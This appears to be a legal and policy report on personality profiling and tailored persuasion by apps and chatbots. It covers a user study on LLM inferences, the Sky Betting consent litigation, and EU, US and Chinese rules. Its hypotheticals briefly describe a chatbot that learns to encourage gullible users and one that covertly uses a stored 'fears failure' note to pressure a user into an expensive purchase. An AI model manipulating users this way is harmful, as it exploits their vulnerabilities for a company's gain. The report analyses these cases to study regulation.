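The clearest real example involves a man with a gambling addiction who was a customer of Sky Betting and Gaming, a bookmaker owned by Flutter Entertainment. The company collected data about him through cookies and sent him personalised marketing between 2017 and 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *Sky Betting Illegally Collected Gambler's Data, Court Rules* (2025). The High Court judge called the profiling "parasitic" and said the man was not deciding "on a fully autonomous basis at all", Bailiwick Express reported. Her ruling no longer stands, because the Court of Appeal held in April 2026 that she had taken the wrong legal approach to proving consent. The High Court will have to consider the case again, according to SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026).

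The data in that case concerned the man's gambling habits, and a company doesn't need a theory of personality to find its most vulnerable customers. If a gambling site estimated loss aversion, the people most at risk might be the loss-tolerant, who reported more gambling in the American surveys, rather than people like Marta. The site could do more harm by using low values of λ to find them than by warning Marta about her free bet.

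### What users accept

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States how they felt about inferences drawn from their own chats. Participants uploaded their histories to a tool that listed what an LLM might conclude about them, including psychological traits. Each person rated about 12 inferences. They chose half themselves, and the tool added the ones it scored as most sensitive.

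Most of the 215 ratings were favourable. Comfort averaged 3.97 out of 5, and people felt far more interested (4.33) than upset (1.67). Still, 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 3.17 for inferences that people found intrusive but expected, and fell to 1.74 when intrusive inferences were also surprising. One woman didn't dispute the inference that she might be socially isolated, but was startled that the system could tell.

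People were more often uncomfortable with inaccurate inferences than with accurate ones. They were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate (9%) and 22 of the about 34 they rated as inaccurate (roughly two-thirds). In one case, the tool took a detail from a job advertisement that a user had pasted in and treated it as a fact about the user. Personality estimates from ordinary chats are wrong much more often than these inferences were, so people might like them less.

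Participants' comfort depended most on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 if the AI company used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to choose advertisements, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Participants said they had chosen to deal with the AI company but not with the others. Some feared that advertisers would exploit health problems, trouble managing time or worries about status. This suggests that users would more readily accept the exercise app using its own estimate than the shop or the gambling site using one it had bought. But each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the study can't show whether people minded the recipient or the purpose.

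One participant instead thought personalisation became creepy when it changed the chatbot's manner, and found visible, advertisement-like recommendations less intrusive "if you're not changing how it talks to you". Trait-based tailoring does change how the chatbot talks. The remark comes from one person, and the whole sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. People willing to upload their chat histories to a research tool are also probably more relaxed about privacy than most.

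Besides an off switch, participants wanted to be able to correct wrong inferences, keep accurate ones from other companies, and have some expire once a task was over. Several wanted to approve each transfer to an outside company. One woman whose profile recorded a single request as a habit complained, "I only asked you one time." Monteiro and colleagues propose showing users each new inference with the messages it was based on, so that they can reject it before the chatbot uses it. They acknowledge that constant requests for permission could become a burden.

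### Which rules would prevent which harm?

Proposals for limiting psychological tailoring address different problems, and a rule that deals well with one may do nothing about another.

| Rule | Hidden influence | Unwanted inference | Wrong labels | Pressure on vulnerable people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users the estimate and how it affects messages | Largely prevents it | No effect | Helps if users can correct them | Little effect |
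| Ask before estimating a trait | Prevents it if the request is specific | Prevents it for people who refuse | Reduces their number | Little effect |
| Limit each estimate to one purpose | No effect | No effect | Stops them spreading | Helps if selling is off limits |
| Ban estimates of certain traits | Prevents it for those traits | Prevents it for those traits | Prevents them for those traits | Helps only if software can't exploit the trait unnamed |
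| Ban tailored marketing in certain settings | Prevents it there | No effect | No effect | Prevents it there |

Disclosure and opt-in suit the exercise app, where Marta's interests and the company's mostly align and she can judge the result herself. They offer much less protection to a customer with a gambling addiction, who may read and understand the notice and still place the bet.

A company could comply with a ban on inferring a particular trait and still exploit that trait, because software that learns from clicks can do so without estimating it. A rule against all tailored marketing in a setting such as gambling or high-cost loans is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether different customers receive different offers. But it also removes harmless tailoring. Susser and colleagues would put political messages under stricter rules than consumer advertising, because they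 consider people's independence more important when they vote than when they shop.

Sunstein doubts that a general ban on manipulation could work, because manipulation takes too many forms for a law to cover without being vague or too broad. He is more open to narrow rules for areas such as consumer finance. Marta's three messages support that approach, since their wording is nearly identical and a law about wording would have to treat them alike.

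Restricting how companies use an inference, rather than banning the inference itself, can let them still use it to protect users. A ban on estimating addiction would stop a gambling company from using the estimate to sell, but also from using it to notice that a customer is in trouble. A better rule would let the company use the estimate to stop its offers and suggest a break, but not to encourage more betting.

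## What the law allows

Marta's exercise app, the clothes shop and the gambling site each estimate her loss aversion and use the estimate to choose a message. The law mostly treats these two steps separately. In the European Union, data protection law applies to both steps, while the AI Act and consumer law mainly concern the second. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so Marta's right to see the estimate would depend on which state she lived in.

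### Estimating a trait in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". Its examples include predicting someone's preferences, reliability or behaviour. Inferring a λ of 2.1 for Marta and storing it with her account fits this definition. The number is her personal data even if it is wrong, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that opinions and assessments about a person can be that person's data.

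The company needs a legal basis for the estimate, and only three of the GDPR's six are realistic. The first applies if the estimate is necessary for a contract with Marta. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court of Justice limited this basis to processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and doubted that even Facebook's personalised content qualified. An exercise app can send reminders without an estimate of λ, so the company would find it hard to rely on this basis.

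The second basis is the company's legitimate interests, which Marta's interests must not outweigh. Her reasonable expectations count here, and she probably doesn't expect a step counter to assess her character. The third is consent, which is the safest basis if the company asks properly. A pre-ticked box isn't valid consent, as the Court held in *Planet49* (2019). A separate directive on electronic privacy usually requires consent anyway for reading data from her phone or browser through cookies, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

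Marta can ask for a copy of the estimate, correct it if it is inaccurate, and object to it. If the company uses the profile for direct marketing, it has to stop as soon as she objects. For other uses based on legitimate interests, it can refuse if it has compelling grounds. She can also take her data to a competing app, but regulators read that right as covering only what she provided or the app observed, such as her step counts, and not what the app inferred, such as her λ.

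Her right to an explanation is narrower. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the GDPR's specific transparency duties on automated decisions apply only when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against the person's rights.

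Choosing between a badge and a streak message will rarely meet this threshold. But European data protection authorities accept that advertising can meet it when it exploits a known vulnerability. Their example is someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans. If the exercise company passed Marta's score to a lender that relied heavily on it, the score itself could count as an automated decision under the Court's reasoning on credit scores in *SCHUFA* (2023).

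### When a personality score becomes health data

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. A company that processes them needs an additional justification, which for most apps means explicit consent. Personality and loss aversion aren't on the list, so a trait score isn't sensitive data as such.

Information that isn't sensitive in itself may still reveal something that is. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian official's public declaration, the EU Court of Justice held that a partner's name was sensitive because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if the medicines don't need a prescription and the customer may be buying them for someone else.

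It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to traits. Nearly everything about a person is weakly related to their health, and a λ of 2.1 is very weak evidence about it. A very high neuroticism score is harder to classify because the trait is closely linked to anxiety and depression. Under the UK regulator's guidance, the classification depends on how certain the inference is. An educated guess isn't special category data unless the organisation uses it to treat the person differently. On that test, an estimate that correlates at 0.4 with a questionnaire usually wouldn't be special category data unless the app acts on the belief that someone is anxious.

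The Court of Justice has been stricter, holding in *Meta Platforms* that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. If courts apply this to psychological profiles, a company can't defend a score that suggests depression by arguing that its model is inaccurate.

The EU is revising these rules through the Digital Omnibus. The Commission had proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which might have taken some profiles outside the GDPR. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that this position keeps the existing definition. The privacy group noyb objects to other parts of the position, which it says create "massive loopholes for AI" (*AI*, 2026).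 Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the current GDPR still applies.

### Inferences under California law

California's Consumer Privacy Act deals with trait estimates more directly than the GDPR. Its definition of personal information includes inferences drawn to create a profile of a consumer's "preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions", behaviour, attitudes, intelligence and abilities. The law covers companies above certain thresholds for revenue or data, so a small app may be exempt.

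In March 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion concluding that consumers can see inferences a company generated about them itself, even if it worked them out from public information. The company doesn't have to reveal its algorithm, but it can't withhold the inferences simply by calling them a trade secret. The opinion doesn't bind courts, though they usually give such opinions weight.

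A consumer's right to delete inferred information is less certain. The right to know covers information a business has collected *about* a consumer, while the right to delete covers information it has collected *from* the consumer. A company could argue that Marta's step counts came from her but her λ did not. If that argument succeeded, she could read her score but not make the company erase it.

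California's privacy agency has also written rules on automated decisions, which companies must comply with by 1 January 2027. When software replaces human judgement in a significant decision about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare, companies must give people notice, a chance to opt out and an explanation. Earlier drafts also let people opt out of profiling for behavioural advertising, but the agency dropped that part, and the final rules state that advertising is not a significant decision. The rules would therefore cover a lender that used Marta's λ to refuse her a loan, but not a shop that used it to choose a banner.

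Washington State's My Health My Data Act protects health information that a company derives from non-health data, including by machine learning. An app that inferred depression from shopping or sleep patterns would need to comply with it. A score for loss aversion alone probably wouldn't count as health information.

### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act doesn't prohibit personality estimates in general. Two of the bans in Article 5, in force since 2 February 2025, cover manipulation and exploitation. Each applies only when all of its elements are present. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

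| Element | Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | Article 5(1)(b), exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Objective or effect | Materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorting behaviour |
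| Decision | One the person would not otherwise have taken | No separate requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

The European Commission explains how it interprets these terms in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are non-binding, as Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and the Court of Justice has final authority over how the terms are interpreted.

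For point (a), the guidelines give the example of personalised manipulation, where a system uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages and causes significant harm. They distinguish this from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and lets people decide for themselves. The Act's preamble also protects common and legitimate advertising that complies with other laws. Using a hidden estimate of a user's loss aversion makes a message look more like manipulation, but hiding the estimate isn't enough to make the message illegal.

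The word "purposefully" will probably be disputed. The Commission thinks a system can meet the test by learning manipulative techniques, for example from user feedback, even if nobody at the company intended it. That would cover a chatbot that learned from thumbs-up ratings to encourage gullible users. A defendant would reply that a technique nobody chose can't be purposeful. The words "objective, or the effect" don't settle this, because they describe the distortion of behaviour, not the technique.

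Point (b) doesn't cover temperament. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version that would have included people's "known or predicted personality traits", but the final text omits those words. According to the guidelines, even loneliness isn't a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it might fall under point (a). Severe debt or poverty can qualify. A long-term mental impairment can count as a disability, so a diagnosed gambling disorder might too. If it does, a gambling site that targeted people with the disorder could break the law, but one that targeted people with a low λ would not.

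For ordinary messages, the harm requirement is the hardest to meet. Financial and psychological harm can count, and small harms can add up over time. Buying an unneeded coat is unlikely to be enough harm, but being drawn back into gambling by a series of messages could be.

### Text, voice and emotion recognition

The AI Act also restricts emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice. These rules generally don't cover an LLM that estimates Marta's personality traits from her typed messages, both because the content of the messages isn't biometric data and because a lasting trait isn't an emotion.

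The distinction can depend on small design choices. If the coach inferred Marta's stress from her typing rhythm or tone of voice, the Commission would treat the data as biometric. The chatbot in the headset experiment, which adapted to heart rate and pupil size, would probably also count as an emotion recognition system. The law bans such systems in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere they are generally legal, but whoever deploys them must tell the people exposed to them.

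### Advertising and unfair practices

The Digital Services Act adds rules for online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. Platforms have to label advertisements and disclose the main reasons a person is seeing one. They can't target advertisements by profiling that uses special categories of data, or by profiling people they know to be minors. The Act also bans manipulative interface design, except for practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. A shop that sells only its own clothes on its own website isn't a platform under the Act.

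Political advertising has stricter rules. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has allowed online political advertisers to use personal data to target people only if they collected the data from those people and obtained their explicit consent for that purpose. The regulation also bans profiling with special categories of data. Collecting the Likes of app users' friends, as Kogan's app did before 2018, would fail the first condition.

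For most commercial messages, the main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices, and others that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort consumers' decisions. The usual test is how an average consumer would react. This fits tailored messages poorly, because their senders choose people who differ from the average. When a practice is aimed at a particular group, the test is how an average member of that group would react. Someone could argue that "people with a high predicted λ" are such a group, but this is untested.

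The directive has a separate test for people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission interprets this list as non-exhaustive, so it can also cover vulnerabilities that depend on the situation. One example is a trader who detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and uses this to time emotional advertisements.

*Compass Banca* (2024) concerned an Italian lender that offered loans together with unrelated insurance. The Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions, but held that framing an offer in this way isn't automatically aggressive or unfair. A challenger would have to show what effect the wording had in the particular case, and most experiments on loss frames find small effects.

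### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the text article by article. Article 10 would prohibit interfaces designed or operated in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", and would cover every trader with an online interface, not only platforms. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

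Other parts are narrower than they may look. Article 12 would stop all traders from targeting advertisements through profiling that uses special categories of data or involves people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Article 13 would restrict harmful personalised pricing for consumers the trader knows to be minors or vulnerable. The new definition of vulnerability adds serious misfortunes and circumstances that impair judgement, but doesn't mention personality.

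The Commission's own impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal omits that ban, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. The ban would have been the most direct restriction on using λ to sell things, depending on how it defined a vulnerability.

Critics disagree about whether the law should go further. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights welcomes the new prohibitions but argues that the proposal still leaves too much to users. Before the proposal's publication, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership argued in *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) that new rules on vulnerability would be redundant and would harm privacy. A company can't avoid exploiting vulnerable people without some way of recognising them. Articles 12 and 13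 address this problem by stating that traders don't have to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it also gives companies a reason not to check whether users are vulnerable.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances but say parts of the text need clarification. Parliament and the member states can still change any part of it, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the final law enters into force.

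### The gambler who ticked the box

An English case against Sky Betting and Gaming is the closest a court has come to addressing the questions in this section. A customer known as RTM argued that the company's targeted offers had fed his addiction and increased his losses. The company had profiled him mostly from his betting transactions.

In January 2025 the High Court ruled that he had not validly consented. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he had taken deliberate steps that indicated agreement, and might even have craved the marketing. But his addiction had impaired his autonomy so much that his consent wasn't free enough. Since the marketing was unlawful, so was the profiling behind it, which she called "parasitic" because it had no separate purpose or legal basis.

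The Court of Appeal overturned this ruling in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* on 21 April 2026. Lord Justice Warby held that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the customer signalled agreement by an action, such as ticking a box, and that this signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. These questions concern the dealings between the company and the customer and the general nature of their relationship, and the customer's actual state of mind is irrelevant.

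His main argument was practical. If hidden impairments could invalidate consent, no company could ever be sure of complying, however good its procedures. Alcohol sellers would face the same problem, as would companies whose customers were secretly being blackmailed by someone else. The gambling company and the UK's data protection regulator had suggested a compromise, in which a company's knowledge of the addiction would count against the consent. The court rejected that as well. Under this ruling, a gambler's consent can be valid even if he later regrets it.

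The profiling could still be unlawful, because the GDPR also requires processing to be fair. Warby suggested that processing might be unfair if a company "knew or should have known" that something had compromised the person's ability to choose. A court could then consider whether the company had broken the Gambling Commission's code for protecting vulnerable people. The gambling company's lawyer had accepted that the company couldn't rely on legitimate interests to market to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler.

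A barristers' note in *The Data Brief* (Guildford) describes the ruling as a relief for companies that do sophisticated profiling. FSP's *SKY Betting Case provides objective answer on consent* emphasises the clarity it gives businesses. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) agrees that the ruling is a relief but warns that the court's side remarks may have made a different line of argument possible. That warning seems justified because RTM's claims of unfairness are still unresolved and the case has to return to the High Court.

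If liability comes to depend on what a company knew, trait estimates could be used against the companies that make them. A gambling site that calculates each customer's risk of addiction creates evidence of what it knew. A general estimate of loss aversion would be much weaker evidence, because low loss aversion is common and most people who have it aren't addicted.

In November 2026 the High Court dismissed a negligence claim against Betfair's operator by the family of Luke Ashton, a customer who died by suicide. *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the court refused to turn the regulator's code into a legal duty of care. *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) reports a legal expert's view that the ruling narrows the circumstances in which an operator can be held to have known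 about a customer's disorder. Negligence and data protection have different legal tests, so the ruling doesn't decide RTM's remaining claims.

Many companies also ignore rules that are already clear. Swansea University's *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds* (2026) reports that 86% of online gambling sites licensed in the UK were breaching the GDPR.

### Consumer protection and chatbot laws in the United States

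The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A truthful banner that stresses what a customer could lose would be a weak case for unfairness, since the injury is small and the customer can close the page. A system that identified people in financial distress and steered them into expensive credit would be a stronger case. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children, including how the companies make money from engagement and use what people tell the chatbots. The orders were part of an inquiry, not a finding that anyone had broken the law.

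State chatbot laws mostly address dangers other than personality profiling. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind users that they aren't human and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties, adds protections for minors, and lets injured users sue. Neither law bans personality profiles. Texas prohibits AI systems that intentionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime, but that ban leaves out nearly all commercial persuasion.

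Utah comes closest to regulating tailoring itself. Its 2025 law on mental health chatbots stops companies from using what a user types to decide which products to advertise or to customise how an advertisement appears. The rule applies even if the software exploits a trait without calculating it. But the law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, so a general assistant or an exercise coach would probably fall outside it.

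### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates both recommendation algorithms and chatbots that imitate people. Since 2022, companies that use recommendation algorithms have had to let users turn off personalised recommendations and select or delete the tags that describe their personal characteristics. These would include a tag such as "loss averse". Under the Personal Information Protection Law, companies that market through automated decisions must also offer an option that isn't based on personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse.

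China's newer measures cover services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025, and the final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They prohibit providers from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions. This prohibition is broader than the EU's ban in that it covers emotional manipulation as such, without a list of protected vulnerabilities, but it applies only to companion-style services and not to a shop's banner.

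Under the measures, providers are also expected to recognise extreme distress and unhealthy dependence in users, and to step in. They can't do this without inferring users' psychological condition. China therefore requires some of the inference that European privacy law discourages, but restricts how providers may use the results.

### A shop banner chosen by predicted loss aversion

Suppose a German shop uses the fashion retailer's method every day and shows "Don't lose your discount" to a visitor because its software predicts that she is loss averse.

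Before the banner appears, the shop needs her consent to read information from her device for the prediction, because it could sell clothes without doing so. If the shop links the prediction to a cookie that singles her out, the GDPR applies even though the shop doesn't know her name. The shop then has to tell her about the profiling and have a legal basis for it. The prediction is very unlikely to be health data.

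If she objects, the shop may have to stop immediately, but only if the banner is direct marketing. The GDPR doesn't define that term. In the RTM case, the gambling company argued that personalised display advertising on other websites wasn't direct marketing, unlike its emails. A banner on the shop's own website is harder to classify. It would be safer for the shop to treat it as marketing and offer a way to turn the targeting off.

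The AI Act almost certainly permits the banner. The classifier is an AI system and the hidden targeting is arguably manipulative, but buying discounted clothes isn't significant harm. Point (b) doesn't apply because loss aversion isn't a listed vulnerability.

Whether a message is lawful under consumer law depends mainly on whether it is true. If the discount never expires, warning people that they might lose it is misleading, however loss-averse they are. If it does expire, *Compass Banca* suggests that warning of the loss isn't unlawful in itself. The shop would be at greater legal risk if it knew that a customer was a compulsive buyer or deep in debt and used that to pressure her.

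Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act could change this answer. A regulator might argue that an interface is "likely to manipulate" if it chooses its wording to exploit a predicted bias. The retailer would reply that both banners are accurate and that most visitors behave the same whichever one they see. The size of the effect would then matter in court, and the retailer's figures, which show an uncertain revenue gain of about 1.7%, would help its defence.

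Changing the size of the discount would trigger other rules. EU law requires traders to tell consumers when an automated decision has personalised a price, and New York requires a notice when an algorithm uses personal data to set a price. A Californian shop that changed only the wording would have fewer obligations. If the state's privacy law covered the shop, it would have to disclose the predicted trait on request, but the rules on automated decisions wouldn't give the customer a right to opt out.

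### A chatbot that stores "fears failure"

Suppose Marta, in the EU, asks a general chatbot for career advice, and it saves the note "User fears failure", much like an entry researchers found in ChatGPT's memory.

The note is personal data, so the GDPR's accuracy rule applies to it. If Marta was only nervous before one interview, she can ask the company to correct or delete the note. She also has a right to see the note itself, so a summary that leaves out details the company considers unsuitable doesn't fully answer a request for access. The company can refuse access for specific reasons, such as protecting other people's rights, but not because the note would embarrass her.

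A note that a user "fears failure" probably isn't health data on its own, since most people fear failure sometimes. A note that the user "has panic attacks before interviews" probably would be, as would "fears failure" if it were stored with a record of the user's therapy. *Meta Platforms* suggests that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rules can apply to the whole set. A chatbot company that stores free text about millions of people can't easily rule out that those rules apply, so getting explicit consent to memory is safer than relying on legitimate interests.

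Using the note to give gentler career advice is unlikely to break the AI Act. The chatbot based the note on text, so writing it doesn't count as emotion recognition. If Marta switched to voice and the chatbot detected fear in her tone, the rules on emotion recognition would apply, even if it saved the same note.

The position changes if the chatbot uses the note to sell her a €5,000 training course, hides that goal and tells her that people who hesitate end up as failures. This could meet every element of point (a), since the technique is covert, the pressure may impair her judgement and the financial harm is substantial. A regulator would still have to show that the tactic made her buy a course she wouldn't otherwise have bought, or was reasonably likely to. Point (b) would apply only if the chatbot exploited a vulnerability it lists, such as her being 15 or unable to pay her debts. A case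 under consumer law would be easier to make, because this kind of pressure can be an aggressive practice even if it causes no significant harm.

If the company instead uses the note to choose advertisements, the Digital Services Act may not help her. Its advertising rules apply to online platforms, which spread information to the public at a user's request, and a private reply to one person doesn't clearly do that. Article 12 of the Digital Fairness Act would avoid this dispute by covering all traders, but it would protect her only if the note counts as health data or another special category. The company could probably still use a plain "fears failure" for advertising, subject to the GDPR's rules on consent and objection.

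In California, Marta could also ask to see the note, because it is an inference about her psychological predispositions. Her right to have it deleted might depend on how the chatbot obtained it. If she typed "I'm afraid of failing", the company collected the information from her. If the model inferred her fear from ten questions about interview technique, the company could argue that the statute gives her no right to have the note deleted.
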